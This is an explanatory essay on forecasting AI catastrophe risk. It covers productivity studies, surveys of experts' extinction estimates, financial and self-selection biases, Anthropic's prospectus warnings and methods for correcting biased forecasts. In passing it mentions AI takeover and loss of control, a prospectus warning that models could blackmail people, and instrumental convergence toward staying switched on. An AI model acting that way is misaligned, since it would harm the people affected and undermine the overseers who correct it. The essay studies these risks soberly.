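The slowdown probably came from the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects, or to later models.

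METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because the people who gained most from AI did not take part. Some refused because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50% of participants did not submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

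This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer would spend half her time without AI on tasks that AI shortens by 60%, and the other half on tasks where it saves nothing. If she submits only the second kind, the experiment will find no benefit, although AI saves her 30% overall. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tries to explain METR's modest overall estimate of a 6% speed-up. It finds speed-ups of 5 to 25% depending on the programmers and tasks, and 20% overall under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect.

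People may overrate AI's help partly because it changes which tasks they do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that would have taken days by hand. Counting those days as time saved would overstate AI's help, because she would never have built the display without it. METR (2026) therefore tried to measure, in a survey of 349 technical workers, how much more value they were creating with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

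Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per day. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that AI agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Insiders can therefore overestimate the strength of the feedback loop, but this affects forecasts less than one might expect. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a calculation that shows why. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He also assumed that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the present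 gain is half as large, the date slips by one doubling, or five months, whereas it slips by 21 months if the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five.

In staff surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later 4 times as fast. Their reported gain over working without AI therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably exaggerate their speed-up. The twelvefold increase is still correct if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but it is too high if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows.

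### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone who underestimated AI's test scores has not necessarily underestimated its dangers, because harm also depends on what AI systems try to do and how well safeguards work. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI able to cause a catastrophe will exist by 2030, and a 5% chance that such AI, if it exists, will cause one by then. Her estimate of the risk is therefore 1%. If she raises the first figure to 60% and keeps the second, her estimate triples to 3%.

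Over a longer period the correction is much smaller. LEAP's median expert already gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050. Raising that 80% to 100% would increase that part of the calculation by only a quarter. Earlier arrival could still increase the danger by leaving less time to develop safeguards, but accounting for that would mean changing the 5%, and we cannot infer by how much from scores on mathematics tests.

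Only one of the four benchmarks in the 2021 forecasts was relevant to safety. It measured how well image-recognition systems handle pictures altered to fool them, and it was the only one on which progress was slower than expected. If forecasters generally underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its reliability, both errors will make their risk estimates too low. However, one image-recognition benchmark is weak evidence of such a pattern.

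The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This check is weak too, because the accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. A participant could score well by knowing about hydrogen prices and still be wrong about AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and they also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. A single mistake could have caused both, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

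*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probability estimates for AI catastrophe are guesses and, unlike most other forecasts, do not come from any validated method. One of its authors, Arvind Narayanan, advises LEAP and values its work, so he does not reject forecasting in general. If he is right about catastrophe, we cannot use a forecaster's errors on benchmarks to work out how to adjust her estimate of the risk, because she did not calculate it from anything that benchmark results could correct.

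Some recent warnings are too vague to score. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Six months is short enough to check, but he gave no probability, so his forecast cannot be given a Brier score.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists.

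## Do people with more to gain give lower estimates, or does the bias run the other way?

If financial interests make people underestimate risk, staff at AI companies should give lower estimates than comparable outsiders. Yet Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the risk at 10 to 25%, while the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at less than 0.5%. Some critics think AI companies and safety researchers exaggerate the danger because both gain when people believe in it. The published estimates do not show which way the bias runs, partly because different groups judged different events.

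### Estimates from surveys and panels

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it surveyed 2,778 people and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

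AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. This was twice the median for the general question, even though the general question covers every way AI could cause such an outcome. When researchers in another study used an open question to ask more than 4,000 AI researchers for their main concern about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

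AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about one person in ten replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Even if people who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, they would still make up about 26% of everyone invited, compared with 51% of respondents. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys argues that critics underestimate how robust the surveys are, partly because she had described the method too briefly.

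The tournament participants judged a narrower event, AI causing extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38% and the median domain expert about 3%. People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event, an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carries in Greek, draws on the institute's surveys to argue that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

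The highest figures for the near future come from a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%.

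But the experts' definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, so a financial crisis that killed nobody could qualify. It also included more than a million deaths, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The 24 risks overlap, so there is no simple way to combine their probabilities. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least about 89%.

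| Group | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| AI safety summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
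| Delphi panel | 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% (mean) |

These differences in wording explain only some of the spread. The superforecasters and the domain experts in the tournament judged the same event, and the experts' median was about eight times as high.

### Company leaders and staff

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that prominent people have given in public. The table shows some of these estimates, with each person's connection to the industry.

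| Person | Connection | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Led AI research at Meta | under 0.01% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 20% |
| Elon Musk | Runs xAI | 10–30% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Runs a safety nonprofit | over 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Works at a safety nonprofit | over 95% |

Amodei and Musk have billions of dollars at stake, but the ranges they give overlap with the estimates of Bengio, a university researcher, and Hinton, who left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. LeCun's low estimate fits the idea that money lowers estimates, though many academics share his doubts about the danger.

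The individuals may also mean different things by "doom". The collection lists Paul Christiano at 46%. In 2023 he explained that this was the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That warning is even harder to compare with other people's estimates.

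Company leaders' risk estimates can be high even if money has biased them downward. Suppose a founder would put the risk at 40% if she had no financial stake in AI, but her stake lowers her estimate to 20%. An outsider with no stake puts it at 5%. The founder's estimate is four times the outsider's, even though money has halved it. This could easily be true of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. To measure the effect of money, we would need to know what the same people would have thought without a financial stake.

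Interviews with staff have a similar problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when the Czech site Smartmania described them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda, who works at DeepMind, said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. But Palisade says the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented.

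Nanda also said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His remark suggests that having something to gain could affect what people believe about their company's effect on the risk without changing their overall estimate of it. An employee can accept a 10% chance of extinction and keep her job with a clear conscience as long as she thinks her company makes the danger smaller. None of the surveys above measured what people believe about their company's effect.

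Surveys comparing AI experts with the public fit the incentive hypothesis better. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts have careers in AI, so they gain more if its development continues. But they also know more about AI, and the question covered jobs, medicine and many other effects as well as catastrophe.

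The estimates people give in public may also differ from what they privately believe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he posted a warning that he said was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, published estimates understate what company leaders believe. Others can't easily check his account because the conversations were private.

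### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly compared industry staff with academics in a small survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

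Industry staff were slightly more dismissive than academics, as the incentive hypothesis predicts. But the groups were tiny. The averages are consistent with 14 people from industry and only seven safety researchers. The gap of 0.3 between industry and academia is smaller than the typical error from chance, about 0.35. The difference went the other way on two other statements. Industry staff were less likely than academics to agree that safety work often slows progress, or that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly.

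The gap between safety researchers and everyone else was much larger, and Field links it to knowledge. The participants who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. A third of all participants had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. About 63% said the same of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

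Field concludes that conversations with sceptics should start by explaining these concepts. Learning about the arguments may well make people more worried, but people who are already worried could also be more likely to read about the danger than those who have dismissed it. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could claim that they worry because they know less about real systems.

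Most of the safety researchers also came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. They had chosen to study AI safety before he surveyed them, so their answers can't show how studying it affects a person's estimate.

### The case that estimates are too high

Someone who thinks that bias raises risk estimates can point to several groups that profit from fear of AI. AI companies can use warnings as advertising, because a product that could destroy the world must be extremely capable. Critics have accused them of this for years. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his company's reputation and business. He replied that some of his warnings can already be verified and others depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can".

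Fear can also help established companies by leading to regulation. Suppose a new law requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a start-up with $20 million could not. Companies that help write the rules can also make them easy to follow. L.A. Times columnist Michael Hiltzik calls the regulation that the big AI firms have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation" in a summary printed with the newspaper's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

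The people who warn about AI for a living have interests too. A nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI will struggle to raise money if its researchers conclude that the chance is one in a million. Its staff would lose their jobs, and perhaps their friends and the feeling that their work matters more than almost anything else. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning applies to them as it does to a company's engineers.

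Even honest safety researchers would give high estimates on average, because worried people choose the job. In the earlier hiring example, the true risk was 10% and the AI company's staff put it at about 3% on average. If only people who put the risk above 20% go into AI safety, about 21% of people qualify, and their average estimate is about 31%. The two groups' average estimates differ tenfold, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

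Self-selection can also affect estimates at a public meeting. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to the altered wording and the advances in AI between the two surveys.

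There is good evidence for this kind of selection, but less for the charge of advertising. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Lovely points out that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, most of its leaders should be spreading it. Instead, the typical big technology chief executive says that AI will overwhelmingly improve the world and that its risks are manageable. For example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, which has gained more than almost any other company from the AI boom, called the AI companies' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

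Defenders of the advertising theory could reply that warnings are profitable only for a company known for safety, such as Anthropic. That is plausible, but it makes the theory much narrower and would not explain why academics such as Bengio are worried.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk became more common, but they find no evidence that one caused the other. A simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT attracted the money and made people more worried. They also note that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk were outside the industry and do not share its executives' possible interests.

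Coxon's complaint also conflicts with the idea of hype. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems could become.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because people have read its warnings in incompatible ways. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company mentioned existential risk and warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment could decline and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

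Some of the document looks like marketing. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had set up Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News reports that the company presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. An investor who finds the warnings convincing may therefore conclude that they should back Anthropic. The company also wrote that it expects the market to "reward" reliable and trustworthy AI.

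But warnings can also put investors off. In the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, and that small investors had "every reason to question that path".

Legal protection is a simpler explanation. Investors in the United States can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, but they have a weaker case if the company warned them. A careful lawyer would therefore mention extinction even if the client thought the chance was one in 100,000. This would also explain why Anthropic discusses remote possibilities such as regulators deciding that its models are sentient. It explains the length of the risk section less well. Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages for risk factors,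 while its rival SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, though SpaceX also has a rocket business with more familiar risks.

The warnings could also be sincere. They agree with what Amodei and Evan Hubinger have said elsewhere, and Anthropic made similar statements long before it had shares to sell to the public. The State of AI, a little-known website, argued in September that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because discussing it set the company apart from its rivals. Repeating the warning in a prospectus was legally riskier, since directors sign the document and can be sued over it, but the same legal rules also gave Anthropic a reason to include it.

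Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's warnings are too weak. He objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. In his view, it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

The wording supports him. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes Anthropic as saying that people have raised concerns about catastrophe "both within our organization" and outside it. An investor wouldn't learn from this that one of the people inside is the chief executive, or how high he puts the risk. Another passage, quoted in the L.A. Times column, limits the danger to AI that companies don't develop and deploy "responsibly". That is much more comforting than Hubinger's view that his company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

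These readings can all be partly right, because the founders may mean what they say, their lawyers may want it on record, and the sales staff may benefit from the attention. The understatement Mowshowitz describes is in how the company presents a risk that its leaders have openly called large. So it is weak evidence that the leaders' own estimates are too low, and the warnings are equally weak evidence that those estimates are too high.

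### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Amodei's wealth is not evidence against his argument that AI could escape human control, just as Huang's chip sales are not evidence against his argument that the fear is overblown. To show that either man has reasoned badly, we have to find the mistake in his argument. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but we can check their point about ChatGPT and investment without trusting them.

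Motives matter when someone asks to be taken on trust. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. She is right to the extent that outsiders can't check what she has seen. Her statements should count for less as a result, but they aren't evidence for the opposite view.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10%. She thinks a company would warn of danger 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because warnings are good publicity. The company's warning should then leave her estimate at 10%, and gives her no reason to lower it to 1%. If she thinks the company would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 40% of the time if it weren't, the warning should raise her estimate to about 18%.

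Explanations based on motives are also too easy to adjust. A critic can say that Anthropic is advertising its power if it publishes a high risk estimate, or protecting its sales if it publishes a low one. Critics can also suspect safety researchers of wanting their work to matter, or of wanting to find that AI is safe because many of them love technology and would like to build it. An explanation that fits either result gains no support from the one that occurs. Someone who thinks money affects estimates has to predict whose estimates will change, when, and in which direction.

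### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from asking the same people repeatedly, both in public and anonymously. The main explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | Money lowers sincere estimates | Different people choose different jobs | Companies exaggerate for publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person before and after joining an AI company | Estimate falls | No change | Public estimate rises, private one does not |
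| Same person before and after selling shares | Estimate rises | No change | Public estimate falls, private one does not |
| Public and anonymous answers from one person | About the same | About the same | Public answer higher |

If Coxon is right about what executives say in private, the last comparison would be reversed, with public answers lower than anonymous ones.

People who join a company also learn things that outsiders don't know, so a change in their estimates may not come from money. Share sales are easier to interpret, because employees learn nothing about AI by selling shares. Researchers could compare employees who are allowed to sell in January with similar colleagues who have to wait until July. If the January group's estimates rise from 10% to 14% while the July group's rise from 10% to 12%, news about AI probably accounts for two points of the January group's rise and the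 sales for the other two. Employees who plan to leave may sell more, so researchers should group people by when the rules let them sell rather than by whether they sold.

Researchers could test for the opposite bias in the same way, by surveying people before they take a job at a safety nonprofit and again after they leave. If estimates rise when people join and fall when they move to unrelated work, the job probably affects their judgement. If the estimates were high all along, worried people chose that career. It would also help to ask everyone how much their employer adds to the risk or reduces it, since that belief best justifies staying.

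OpenAI's prospectus will provide a cruder comparison if the company goes public in 2027 as expected. If OpenAI describes extinction in much the same way as Anthropic did, legal caution would be a good explanation for both, although OpenAI's lawyers will have read Anthropic's filing and may copy it. If OpenAI hardly mentions extinction, Anthropic's warnings probably reflect its founders' convictions or its brand more than legal caution.

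## How do forecasters correct for these biases?

Nobody has yet run the before-and-after surveys that would show how much financial incentives or self-selection change people's estimates of AI risk, so forecasters who suspect a bias have to correct for it without knowing its size. They have several methods, mostly borrowed from fields where outcomes are common enough to check. There is fairly good evidence that these methods work for building projects, but little evidence that they work for AI catastrophe.

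### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess but had not used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

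Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to explain the difference between an inside view, which starts from the details of a plan, and an outside view, which starts from what happened to similar plans. His method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
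2. Work out how the outcomes of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. A planner who will accept a 50% chance of going over budget should add 15% to the estimated cost, and one who will accept only a 20% chance should add 32%, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. For railways the additions are 40% and 57%.

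The British government has required such additions, which it calls optimism bias uplifts, for about two decades. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to base them on their own organisation's past forecasting errors. Officials without records of those errors can use the generic figures for construction costs in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

| Type of project | Starting uplift | Uplift to aim for by the time of the contract |
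|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

The last category includes software and "leading edge projects". Officials always start from the higher figure and may reduce it only with clear, preferably independently checked, evidence that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

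Flyvbjerg designed the transport uplifts, so he isn't a neutral judge of reference class forecasting. But *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the usual techniques on data from real projects, and the method gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

Planners can still defeat the method by choosing a convenient class. Edinburgh's tram planners did this, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). They classed the line as standard civil engineering, a category with only three projects in the Treasury's data, all of them roads. This lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. They then cut it to 24% because they were managing the risks better, although nobody could know before construction whether this would work. In the final plan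 they dropped the uplift and relied on a risk analysis that gave a 15% allowance a 90% chance of being enough. The tram went 52% over budget after inflation. Under the government's own figures for railways, which the planners could have used, they would have added 57% for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

Flyvbjerg thinks the method does little good when people understate costs on purpose. Cities that compete for national funds gain from low estimates, so they have no reason to adopt a method that raises their estimates unless someone penalises bad forecasts. AI companies that compete for investors may be in much the same position.

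The larger problem is that AI has no good reference class. Flyvbjerg admits that finding one is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything on record. A rule from the mathematician Laplace shows how much the estimate depends on the class chosen. If something has never happened in *n* trials, its chance in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2) under the rule. Someone who treats advanced AI as the next of 1,000 new technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets about 0.1%. Counting only 100 major technologies gives 1%, and counting only ten that transformed the whole economy gives 8%. A more worried forecaster might look instead at what happened to animals when a more intelligent species arrived, and get a much higher figure.

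Narrower questions about AI have better reference classes than broader ones. For example, engineers could use the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs to estimate the rate in similar tests. Todd's rule that work company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen is already an uplift of up to 200% on their schedules.

### Discounting interested testimony

A reader who distrusts an assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount the assessor's claims. Suppose 10% of new AI models are unsafe. A neutral assessor calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. An assessor with an interest in selling the models calls 99% of safe models safe, but also 60% of unsafe ones. The table shows the results if each assesses 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe.

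| | Neutral assessor | Interested assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called safe | 855 | 891 |
| Unsafe models called safe | 20 | 60 |
| **Chance of danger after "safe"** | **2%** | **6%** |
| Safe models called unsafe | 45 | 9 |
| Unsafe models called unsafe | 80 | 40 |
| **Chance of danger after "unsafe"** | **64%** | **82%** |

The interested assessor's reassurance is still useful evidence, since it lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6%. But a warning from this assessor is stronger evidence of danger than one from the neutral assessor, because someone who gains from good news rarely gives bad news by mistake. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements they would normally exclude, because people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them.

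AI companies rarely call a model unsafe, so a reader has to look for smaller admissions. Anthropic made one in September 2026 when it changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI made a larger one when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Both are stronger evidence than another reassuring rating would be.

Forecasters should not count several reassurances from the same company separately unless the people giving them judged the evidence independently. If two assessors with the interested assessor's error rates independently said "safe", the chance of danger would fall to about 4%, but it would stay at 6% if the second only repeated the first.

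The method's weakness is that nobody knows the real error rates. If the interested assessor called 95% of unsafe models safe instead of 60%, its reassurance would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.6%. Researchers have compared sponsored medical trials with others, but nobody has done this for AI safety assessments. The reader also has to know which conclusion benefits the assessor. If a company gains publicity from frightening people, its warnings should also be given less weight.

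### Allowing for a flawed argument

An assessment can be wrong even when its author has no bias at all, because the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The reader needs to add the risk that remains if it is not:

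P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1%, and a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that its argument is sound and that the risk would be 10% if it isn't. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. More than half of this comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

The correction is much larger for tiny risks. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to lawsuits over dangerous experiments, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities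 below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far lower than the chance that someone made a mistake in the calculation.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work contains serious mistakes. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These figures suggest that one in 1,000 is an optimistic guess at the error rate for any complicated argument, although none of them comes from AI risk reports.

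To judge whether an argument is sound, forecasters can ask separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. In an AI safety report, the theory might be that an AI system's written reasoning reveals its plans. The model might be that the company's tests resemble real use, and the calculations might be the staff's counts of the results. If the theory, model and calculations have a 95%, 90% and 98% chance of being right, the argument has about an 84% chance of being sound. A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt, but only if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions.

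The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. The next table shows how much this number affects the overall risk estimate, and that the adjustment does not always raise it.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
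| 95% | 80% | 10% | 78% |

A critic who thinks AI is obviously dangerous will put a higher figure in the third column than a sceptic will, so the method moves some of the disagreement to that figure. It still prevents anyone from taking a very small or very large estimate at face value.

### Pooling estimates

Averaging many people's estimates removes much of the random error. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest at a livestock fair, where 787 people had guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

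When several estimates of a rare event's probability are combined, the result depends on which average is used. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.5%, about a quarter of the ordinary mean. To calculate it, one converts each probability into odds, multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

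The ordinary mean fits a situation where one of the five forecasters has the right theory and nobody knows which. The highest estimates dominate it, so it hardly changes if the most optimistic forecaster lowers her figure from 0.1% to 0.001%. The geometric mean treats the five estimates as imprecise readings of the same risk. The same change would lower it from 3.5% to 1.4%, so one extremely confident forecaster can reduce it substantially. The median is harder for one person to move, but it ignores how far apart the other estimates are. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, the mean was more than three times the median, so it matters which one is quoted.

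Any of these averages can also be wrong when people have seen different evidence. Suppose the starting chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. Two testers each find a separate warning sign that is three times as likely in a dangerous model, so each arrives at 25%. Their average is also 25%, but someone who knew about both signs would put the chance at 50%. The average estimate from a group of well-informed specialists can therefore be too low, or too high if each has found a different reason for reassurance.

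Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that every forecaster shares, and it helps much less when errors are even partly shared. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, *n* forecasters are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to about two. People who work at the same few companies and read the same blogs could easily make errors this correlated.

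The choice of forecasters matters as much as the choice of average. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the 2022 tournament, one commenter compared the superforecasters with Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with a good record. The two groups appeared to disagree strongly about AI risk. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and knew more about the technology, but noted that the groups had answered different questions. Including both groups doesn't show which is right, but it avoids treating one group's shared assumptions as the view of forecasters in general.

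### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. They agree on the wording of the question, explain their reasons and look for observations that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after its tournament revealed large disagreements about AI.

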